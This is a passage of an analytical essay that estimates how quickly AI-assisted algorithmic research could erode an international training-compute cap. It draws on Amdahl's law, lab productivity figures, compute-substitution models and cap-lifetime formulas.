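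An Anthropic project on AI safety is the clearest example of how easily such gains disappear at scale. AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But the resulting method "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models", and people had chosen both the problem and the scoring.

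In each of these projects, agents did well when a computer could score an attempt with little compute. This is partly true of training efficiency, because loss at a given number of operations is easy to measure in small runs. It is harder to measure at 10^24 FLOP, where a single trial would use the whole legal allowance for a run. Agents can therefore produce many candidates at small scale, but finding out which ones matter under a cap remains slow and compute-intensive.

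### How much the remaining work limits the speed-up

If AI systems speed up only part of the research, the rest sets a limit on the whole. Let f be the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s the factor by which it does so. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a project that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole project can go. If a project needs five weeks for coding and experiments and five weeks for everything else, AI could at most double the project's speed, even if it reduced the time for coding and experiments to zero.

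| Share of work sped up (f) | Overall speed-up at s = 4 | Overall speed-up at s = 10 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 20 |

This is why the jump from 3 to 52 in Anthropic's test matters less than it seems. If work of that kind made up half of a project, speeding it up by a factor of 3 would make the whole project 1.5 times as fast, and a factor of 52 would make it 1.96 times as fast. Even faster coding would then add almost nothing. An AI system that became somewhat better at choosing experiments could add more, because it would raise f.

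The formula also helps to check claims about productivity. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they could without AI. For research as a whole to go 4 times faster, AI would have to speed up at least three quarters of the work, even if it did that share instantly. Anthropic thinks the true productivity gain was somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

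Researchers can partly escape the limit by changing how they work. The formula assumes a fixed mix of tasks, but a team with cheap coding agents might test twenty ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Anthropic thinks that most progress comes from small steps that agents can largely carry out, and that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart. That seems plausible for training efficiency, where Gundlach and colleagues found that most innovations gave gains of less than a factor of 2. But the extra experiments need compute, and someone still has to choose which results to scale up. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

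### The laboratories' figures and the evidence against them

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, using Epoch's scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" is level 4 on the scale, where the AI system completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

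An index value of 26 percent is compatible with anything from a modest gain in research speed to roughly a doubling. If the AI-led 26 percent of the work took no time and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If that work instead went 10 times as fast, another 64 percent went 1.5 times as fast and the last 10 percent stayed the same, research would go about 1.8 times as fast. These speedups are invented, and the calculations assume that each share of the work takes up the same share of the time, which may not be true.

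OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff used about three working days of agent time for each working day of their own. In July, as Kirgis and colleagues note, OpenAI had also advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the post-training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but it didn't mention this in the model's 81-page system card. Even if the claim is right, it concerns staff time, and the smaller model may have needed just as many operations to train.

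Anthropic's safety assessment of Claude Opus 5 is more cautious than its index. Anthropic found that the model was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers" and didn't cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. This doesn't contradict the 26 percent, since an assistant can do a quarter of the tasks well and still be unable to replace the people who connect them. But the threshold is too high for this finding to be reassuring about a cap. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic risk report, objects that the company's overall argument misses the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A system that passes every test for full automation risk could therefore still make a cap erode considerably faster.

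Kirgis and colleagues provide the best independent evidence that full automation is still some way off. They obtained the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional credits for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

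The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of fixing it. They left more than half of their model-use budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

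Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. A more important limitation is that neither paper was about training efficiency. An agent that cannot tell whether an open-ended question has a good answer may still be able to tell whether a training run reached its target loss with fewer operations. The study is good evidence that people still have to direct research, but weaker evidence that AI systems can't speed up the kind of research that erodes a cap.

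Outsiders can't settle the matter with what the companies publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available evidence as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees. Those evaluators could measure what the index leaves out, such as how many months a new training method takes to get from first idea to main run.

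### Which assistants a cap would leave in place

If existing models were grandfathered in, a cap that began in late 2026 would still let researchers use Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and any newer models released by then. In August 2025, the tests supported Scher and colleagues' judgement that existing models weren't obviously able to advance AI much. Opus 4 had done less well on Anthropic's training code than a skilled person does in a working day, and GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no progress on the speedrun. That judgement is harder to defend for the 2026 models, which far outperform people on Anthropic's training code and make small gains on the speedrun.

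Governments could restrict the strongest assistants separately, since most of them run only on their developers' servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests keeping a model's weights inside a secure data centre and monitoring its use there. That wouldn't work for models whose weights have already been released publicly. The paper also suggests designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. But a plain compute cap doesn't prohibit looking for more efficient training methods, so that refusal wouldn't cover it.

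Restricting one model might also shift the work to another. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August 2026, the chips it allocated to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in a week. Increased use of other models offset about 85 percent of the decline. OpenAI was restricting the models that researchers trained and experimented on rather than their assistants, but researchers who lost their best assistant would probably switch to the next best.

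A low cap would at least slow the arrival of better assistants. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, developers couldn't use more compute to train a successor to Mythos Preview, so the share of research that AI can speed up would grow more slowly. That share could still grow through fine-tuning within the legal allowance and better software around existing models. Bicker claims that Aster makes discoveries more than 20 times faster than earlier agent systems because it needs fewer attempts, and a training cap wouldn't restrict such an improvement.

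## Whether efficiency research can be done under the cap

A cap on each training run doesn't limit the number of runs. Researchers looking for more efficient methods do much of their testing on small models, so they could keep working while the cap was in force. Only a limit on experiment compute, the total used to find and test new methods, would restrict them. The slowdown would depend on whether good ideas have to be tested at large scale, and on whether extra research labour can make up for fewer experiments.

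At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a laboratory with 10,000 H100s could complete about 31,000 runs a year of just under 10^22 FLOP each. The MIRI draft requires no permission for runs of that size. The same laboratory could instead complete about 310 runs a year at 10^24 FLOP, the lowest proposed ceiling. The draft also restricts some research directly, but a cap on run size alone would leave all of these experiments legal.

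### Limits on runs, operations and hardware

Two other kinds of limit would affect small experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, calls them FLOP caps and hardware caps. A FLOP cap gives each researcher or company a budget of operations for a period, such as 10^21 FLOP a month. A hardware cap limits the combined speed of the AI chips that each may own and use.

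| Limit | Example | Operations possible in a year |
|---|---|---|
| On each run | 10^24 FLOP per run, with 10,000 H100s | 3 × 10^26 FLOP, over any number of runs |
| On total operations | 10^21 FLOP a month | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| On hardware | 8 H100s | 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP |

A monthly compute budget limits research most directly, but enforcing it requires counting every operation. Barnett suggests that governments could allocate time on centralised cloud computers or require chips that count their own operations. A hardware cap requires only a register of chips and a way to verify their locations, but it is looser because researchers can do more computation by running the same chips for longer.

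The MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100s isn't a hardware cap in this sense, because owners may run much larger clusters under monitoring.

### What past innovations took to develop

To find out how much research such limits would have prevented, Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024, regardless of how often other researchers cited them. For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the total compute used to train all of the paper's models, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded the speed of the hardware where the paper gave enough detail.

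The experiments reported in the 2017 Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on a single machine with eight chips. Eight H100s could repeat them in about an hour and a half.

Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Most of these are better ways to divide the same arithmetic among many chips. Their inventors didn't need to train a whole model to check them, because the result is mathematically identical, but they did need many chips for a short time.

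Barnett found that either a limit on total operations equal to GPT-2's training compute or a hardware cap of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the innovations. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Training GPT-2 took on the order of 10^21 FLOP, several times less than the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI draft begins to require oversight of a single run. Two thirds of the 36 innovations used less than 10^22 FLOP across all their reported experiments. The largest total was 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, for a method that trains a model to predict several words at once. Each innovation would therefore have fit within the compute that the lowest proposed ceiling allows for one run.

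These counts look less alarming once faster code is set aside. Thirteen of the innovations only perform the same arithmetic more efficiently, so they don't raise A. The other 23 were more expensive to develop:

| Compute used in reported experiments | All 36 innovations | The 23 that change the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^21 FLOP | 18 | 7 |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | 24 | 12 |
| Below 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 16 |
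| Below 10^24 FLOP | 36 | 23 |

A budget of 10^21 FLOP per project would have allowed half of the innovations, but fewer than a third of those that could erode a cap.

The hardware cap has the opposite weakness. A cap of eight H100s would mostly have blocked the wrong innovations, ones that don't reduce the number of operations as the MIRI draft counts them. Hardware speeds are known for 23 of the 36 innovations, and nine of those clearly needed more than eight H100s. Eight of the nine are methods for running the same arithmetic across many chips, and the ninth stores numbers in fewer bits. However, the hardware is unknown for most of the recent innovations that do change the arithmetic.

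The experiments have been getting larger. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the number of operations grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware speed grew by a factor of 2.14 a year. Chip performance per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers must also have been spending more. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 used more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP, over a thousand times as much as the Transformer.

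If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks limits at those levels might slow progress by then. But the growth in compute use may partly reflect what researchers had available rather than what they needed. Experiments used more operations where researchers had faster hardware, and researchers with a thousand chips have little reason to design experiments that need only ten.

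### What the catalogue leaves out

The largest omission is failed experiments. Published papers describe the attempts that worked, and Barnett has no record of how many failed first. If counting the failures raised every total tenfold, 29 of the 36 innovations would still be below 10^24 FLOP. If it raised them a hundredfold, 24 would be. Even a large correction therefore leaves most of this research possible for a laboratory with a few hundred chips, but much of it would then be too large for a budget of 10^21 FLOP a month.

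The paper that introduces a method often tests it only on small models, and other teams later use much more compute to confirm that it works on large ones. The catalogue mostly counts the first paper, and it leaves out the earlier research on which each innovation built.

The catalogue also omits unpublished work from closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have the most chips and may do research that needs them. It doesn't cover post-training either, where experiments may have needed less compute when most of the innovations it lists appeared.

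All of these gaps except the last suggest that research takes more compute than the catalogue shows. But researchers under a strict limit would change how they work. Barnett expects them to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods suited to small models. The past figures come from a period when leading laboratories had plenty of compute, so they don't show how little researchers could manage with.

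### The case that good ideas need large tests

A 2023 forum post, *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, drew comments on both sides of this question. One commenter pointed out that better software requires many small runs, which limits on large runs wouldn't block. Another argued that most of the clever ideas of the past decade would never have appeared if computing had stayed as expensive as it was in 2011, because researchers would have done less trial and error and their results on tiny models would have convinced nobody. A third recalled that DeepMind had tried something like 17 configurations of AlphaGo, its Go-playing system, before one worked.

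The second commenter's argument is about the price of compute, and a per-run cap doesn't make small experiments more expensive. The argument applies more to a limit on hardware or total operations. Even under such a limit, the comparison with 2011 is only partly relevant, because researchers would start with everything learned since then.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) divides innovations into those that help at any scale and those that help only when developers use a lot of compute. Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested several on a model with 165 million parameters, about a tenth the size of the full GPT-2. Three that help at any scale together cut the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of about 3.5. Innovations that depend on scale can give gains of 10- to 50-fold or more in large models, and Josephson attributes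 perhaps 99 percent of all past gains to them. If such innovations look useless in small tests, a laboratory without much compute will discard them.

Josephson's main example, the Transformer, doesn't fit that last step well. Its advantage grows with scale, but its inventors demonstrated it with 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and it already beat the LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' much smaller runs. A small test can therefore show that a method is better, even if it doesn't show how much the advantage will grow with scale.

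Josephson's evidence has other limits, some of which he acknowledges. His team classified innovations partly by which models had used them, instead of testing each at several model sizes. FlashAttention, one of the three innovations behind the 3.5-fold gain, is on Barnett's list of code that does the same arithmetic faster. Multi-query attention, another example, mainly saves memory, and Josephson puts its gain in training compute at 1x, meaning no gain.

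The recent DeepSeek methods support Josephson's view better. He credits much of DeepSeek-V3's efficiency to a new form of attention and a mixture-of-experts design, both of which work best at scale. In Barnett's data, the experiments behind them took 1.6 × 10^23 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP respectively. A budget of 10^21 FLOP a month would have made both methods very slow to develop, but a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per run would not have stopped them. Josephson expects hardware limits to slow such discoveries without halting progress, because smaller improvements would continue.

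### Ten times as much research labour

AI assistants add research labour, but they don't add chips for experiments. Economists describe how two inputs combine with a formula called a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weight on labour and compute, it is:

I = (0.5 L^p + 0.5 K^p)^(1/p)

Here L is research labour, K is experiment compute and I is the total research input they produce. All three equal 1 at the start. The number p describes how easily labour and compute can replace each other. They are interchangeable at p = 1, and each depends more on the other as p falls.

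Suppose AI raises L to 10 while K stays at 1. The table also shows what happens if compute has a weight of two thirds and labour one third:

| p | Research input, equal weights | Research input, compute weighted two thirds | Limit with unlimited labour, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.2 | 2.2 | None |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 3.0 | None |

At p = −1, researchers soon have more ideas than they can test. Ten times as much labour multiplies research input by only 1.8, and no amount of labour could more than double it.

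As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the square root of L × K. Extra labour always helps, but doubling it raises research input by only about 41 percent, and a tenfold increase in labour multiplies research input by about 3.2.

At p = 0.5, labour can replace many experiments. Researchers might choose their tests more carefully, learn more from each result or stop bad runs early. Research input then rises by a factor of 4.3, which is less than half the increase in labour.

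The two-thirds weight comes from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which estimates that compute makes up 59 to 75 percent of what a leading laboratory spends on research staff and compute together. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should match its contribution to output. If that holds here, a 1 percent increase in compute adds about 0.67 percent to research input, and a 1 percent increase in labour adds about 0.33 percent.

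A tenfold increase in labour is a generous assumption for partial automation. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is more realistic, though probably still too high. With L = 4 and equal weights, research input rises to 1.6 at p = −1, 2.0 as p approaches 0 and 2.25 at p = 0.5, so the value of p makes little difference at this stage.

A research input of 3.2 would probably make A grow less than 3.2 times as fast, because researchers working in parallel sometimes duplicate one another's work and the easiest improvements tend to come first.

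### Estimates of how well labour replaces compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute in AI research, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If σ is above 1, labour and compute can largely replace each other, and if it is below 1, a shortage of one limits the value of the other.

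The estimate of σ comes from what the companies bought. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company will buy much more compute per researcher if it can easily replace labour with compute, but will hardly change its mix if it needs the two in fixed proportions.

Whitfill and Wu used two versions of the model. The first treats compute as a number of operations and gives σ = 2.58, or p of about 0.6. With equal weights, ten times as much labour would then multiply research input by about 4.6.

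The second version assumes that what researchers need is experiments close in size to the largest training runs. It measures research compute as the number of such experiments a company can afford:

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

The factor x is how far researchers can scale down. If they can learn what they need from a run one thousandth of full size, x is 1,000. This version gives σ = −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

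The two versions give different results because the price of an operation fell while the price of a full-size experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If compute is measured in operations, they were moving towards the input that had become cheaper, which suggests that compute could replace labour. If it is measured in near-full-size experiments, they were spending more on an input that had become more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

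The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, which could badly distort the second result. The first result depends heavily on how the price of compute is calculated. When they used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the line between substitutes and complements.

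Before this paper appeared, Epoch AI had borrowed σ = 0.7 from estimates for American manufacturing, equivalent to p of about −0.4. At that value, unlimited labour could make progress at most about 6 times faster. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, argues that manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. The manufacturing estimates compare cases in which the ratio of labour to capital differs by perhaps a factor of 2, whereas AI could multiply research labour many thousands of times. They also cover only increases in the number of workers, not in their intelligence or speed.

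Davidson's other main argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so if A doubles, researchers can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. He also doubts that research depends on near-full-size tests. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer such tests were possible, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. Josephson answers that leading laboratories could still run experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which was enough to spot promising methods.

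Davidson's best guess, in what Forethought describes as a rough research note, is that p lies between −0.2 and 0. At p = −0.2, unlimited labour could speed up progress by a factor of about 32, compared with Epoch AI's limit of 6. The two positions are much closer for partial automation. Ten times as much labour multiplies research input by 2.4 at Epoch AI's p = −0.4, and by 2.8 to 3.2 across Davidson's range.

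Two theoretical papers still treat experiment compute as a possible bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models it alongside human labour, data and the compute that runs AI researchers, and explains how a shortage of any of them could weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour and leaves the experiment bottleneck to future research. Ho and Whitfill propose testing the bottleneck more directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Such an experiment would also come close to showing the effect of a FLOP cap.

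### How a cap changes the supply of experiments

These estimates come from companies whose largest runs kept growing. A cap stops that growth, which weakens the argument that researchers will run short of full-size experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, the supply of experiments depends on research compute divided by the size of the final run. Suppose a company's research compute equals one third of a full-size run. If a cap makes the largest legal run 100 times smaller and the company keeps its chips, the same research compute is enough for 33 runs at the new maximum size.

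The effect is strongest under a low ceiling. At 10^24 FLOP, the laboratory with 10,000 H100s can complete a full-size test in a little over a day. At 10^27 FLOP, a full-size test would take about three years. A low ceiling keeps legal models weaker at first, but it also makes it easier to do the research that erodes the ceiling. The MIRI draft limits this by allowing only approved methods between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so researchers would have to judge an unapproved method from runs at most a hundredth the size of the ceiling.

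Governments could counter the extra labour by reducing experiment compute. Suppose AI multiplies labour by ten and a new limit cuts experiment compute to a tenth. With equal weights, research input would fall to 0.2 times its original level at p = −1 and approach its original level as p approaches 0. At p = 0.5 it would rise to 3.0 times its original level, less than a third below what it would be without the limit.

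A cut from 10,000 H100s to eight would be far more severe, a factor of 1,250. The formula is unreliable for a cut that large, for the reason Davidson gives about manufacturing data. It would also reduce the number of AI assistants a laboratory could run on its own chips. But if researchers could still rent assistants from a large data centre, they could use all eight chips for experiments.

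## How long a fixed cap holds as research speeds up

A fixed cap fails when better training methods close the gap between the strongest model it allows and the weakest model that would be dangerous. How long that takes depends on the width of the gap and the speed of research. The simplest formula for the cap's lifetime is:

T = ln G / (m × ln g)

T is the cap's lifetime in years. A dangerous model needs G times the effective compute that the cap allows on its first day. Without AI's help, algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year. AI makes that growth m times as fast, so with m = 2, researchers make two years of progress in one.

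The table below assumes that G is 100 and uses three published estimates of g and two values of m. With ten times as much research labour, m is 1.8 if labour is a poor substitute for experiments and 4.3 if it is a good one.

| Speed-up from AI | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 (none) | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| m = 1.8 | 2.3 years | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |
| m = 4.3 | 1.0 year | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |

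How long the cap lasts depends on the logarithm of G, so even large changes in G have a modest effect. At g = 3 and m = 1, the cap lasts 2.1 years if G is 10 and 6.3 years if G is 1,000. Setting the cap at 10^27 FLOP instead of 10^24 divides G by 1,000, so with the same g and m it lasts 6.3 fewer years.

Delaying the agreement also shrinks G. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time an agreement takes effect, models trained at their proposed ceiling will be more capable, potentially much more, than models trained with the same compute today. At g = 3, each year of delay cuts G to a third of its previous value.

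Nobody knows G, which is partly why Scher and colleagues propose a low ceiling. But existing models set a minimum. If a model that took 10^26 FLOP with current methods isn't dangerous, then G must be more than 100 under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, the same model doesn't rule out danger from even the first legal run, which could be ten times larger.

Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. G would have to be about 3 for a cap to fail within six months at g = 10 and m = 1.

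The formula also assumes that developers train at the full cap and that a single value of A applies to every dangerous skill. It leaves out gains from letting a finished model reason for longer, which could make a capped model dangerous sooner. Its most doubtful assumption is that g and m stay constant.

### Counting AI's help only once

The values of g and m need the same baseline. The estimate of g = 3 comes from models released up to 2023, before coding agents became common. Later estimates of g already include some help from AI, so multiplying them by a speed-up measured against research without AI counts part of that help twice.

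The best recent evidence on m is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

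METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, these might have started it but can't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

This evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other weaknesses that METR acknowledges. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. METR's overall range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.

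If capability grew 1.9 times as fast, algorithmic efficiency must have accelerated by more than that, because the growth of training compute didn't accelerate. Suppose Anthropic's training compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, in line with the industry's long-run trend, and its efficiency at first grew threefold a year. In natural logarithms, compute then contributed 1.5 a year to the growth of effective compute and efficiency contributed 1.1, for a total of 2.6. For the total to rise 1.9-fold, to 4.9, while compute still contributes 1.5, efficiency must contribute 3.4, about three times as much as before.

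If AI caused 80 percent of that increase, m is about 2.7. If g is 10 instead, m is about 2.2. With G = 100, the cap would last about a year and a half in the first case and 11 months in the second. These figures hold only if everyone progresses as fast as that one company and its methods work as well at the capped size.

They also assume that research budgets keep growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. Efficiency improvements came to threefold a year while the resources used to find them grew about as fast. If an agreement froze those resources, past values of g would overstate future progress.

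### When each model helps to build the next

AI can speed up research under a cap in two ways. Researchers can keep using the same models, which continue to find improvements but don't get better at research. Or they can create a feedback loop by using the improvements to train a stronger model with all the compute the cap allows, then using that model to help find more improvements.

Diminishing returns work against both. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more effort. Whether the loop can overcome this depends on its strength, F:

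F = r × u × k

- r is the return to research: the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises for each 1 percent of extra research effort.
- u is the proportional increase in research effort when AI models improve by one point on a capability index.
- k is the number of points a model gains when the natural logarithm of its effective compute rises by 1.

If researchers raise efficiency by 1 percent, a new model trained at the cap scores 0.01 × k points higher, which raises research effort by u × k percent. That extra effort eventually raises efficiency by another r × u × k percent.

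If F is 0.5, an initial gain of 1 percent leads to further gains of 0.5 percent, 0.25 percent and so on, for a total of about 2 percent. If F is above 1, each gain is larger than the last, so progress accelerates even if nobody adds people or chips. Economists call this self-sustaining acceleration.

This gives a more general version of the lifetime formula for a world in which people and chips stay fixed:

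yearly growth rate of A = m × ln g / A^(d × (1 − F))

Here d describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. With no loop, once A has risen 100-fold, the same researchers raise it at a tenth of the original rate if d = 0.5, and at a hundredth if d = 1. The table shows how long a cap would last with G = 100, g = 3, m = 1 and r = 1.

| Strength of the loop | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
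| F = 0 (the same models throughout) | 16 years | 90 years |
| F = 0.6 | 6.9 years | 12 years |
| F = 1 | 4.2 years | 4.2 years |
| F = 1.2 | 3.4 years | 2.7 years |

The cap lasts 4.2 years, as in the simple formula, when F = 1 and the loop exactly offsets diminishing returns. Without a loop, freezing the number of people and chips would make the cap last several times longer. Even a loop too weak to sustain itself can shorten the cap's lifetime substantially. At d = 0.5, a loop with F = 0.6 reduces it from 16 years to about 7.

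When F is above 1, widening the gap G adds little to the cap's lifetime. At F = 1.2 and d = 1, raising G from 100 to 10,000 extends it only from 2.7 to 3.8 years.

The level of the cap affects when the loop can start. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, researchers would at first keep using the stronger grandfathered models. If the best of those took 10^26 FLOP to train, efficiency would have to rise 100-fold before a new model trained at the cap could match it. Fine-tuning the old models could start a weaker loop sooner. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the full loop could start at once.

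### How strong the loop is

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors put rough numbers on this condition. They set r at 1 because efficiency and research inputs had both grown about threefold a year. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, k is about 6.5. With these values, F exceeds 1 only if u is more than 0.15, so each one-point improvement in AI models has to raise research effort by at least 15 percent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

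Cunningham and his co-authors estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9 percent per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. The estimate spreads that gain over the 16 points, compounded, which makes F about 0.6. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

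This is a very loose calculation. The fourfold gain is very likely too high, and it refers to Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8. Correcting it would lower F, but a different value of g could raise F by more:

| Yearly efficiency factor (g) | Return to research (r) | u needed for F above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.07 |

These values assume that research inputs still grew threefold a year. At g = 10, the estimated 9 percent would already be enough. But inputs may have recently grown faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. The result therefore depends largely on two growth rates that outsiders can't measure well.

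Earlier studies looked at the return to research without AI's help. According to the same paper, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025) found that software progress doesn't sustain itself merely because each discovery makes later ones easier, and that it needs another source of feedback, such as better AI researchers. If AI did all the research and each doubling of efficiency doubled the research effort, u × k would equal 1 and only r would matter. At r = 1, full automation would be exactly at the threshold.

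Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He cites OpenAI's records of real research tasks, in which the company's models finished only 86 percent of tasks shorter than 15 minutes without human help and succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. On METR's coding benchmark, Mythos Preview succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that take people three hours. Naam recognises that the two sets of tasks differ, but he thinks the gap shows how much harder real research is.

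The best reply is that AI can speed up research without working alone. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, yet METR found that the company's pace of progress had nearly doubled. METR's data also weaken Naam's argument that there was no sign of acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. That reading is much harder to defend once the unreleased models are included.

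A loop with F below 1 can also double the speed of research for a time, so METR's finding doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold. But a cap can fail without self-sustaining acceleration, because developers only have to close a finite gap. At g = 10, they could close a 100-fold gap in two years with no speed-up. Naam's argument is therefore stronger against an imminent explosion in AI capabilities than as a defence of a fixed cap.

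Other economists also expect diminishing returns to outweigh the gains from automating research. The Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI systems have advanced quickly by persistently working through easy gains that people had missed.

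More recent staff surveys suggest a stronger loop but don't establish one. In October 2026, Anthropic employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort really doubled, F would be above 1 as long as the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

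In a July 2026 research note for METR, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration and don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming. This uncertainty is a reason not to rely on the longer lifetimes in the tables, even though the central estimate of F is below 1.

### What could end the erosion

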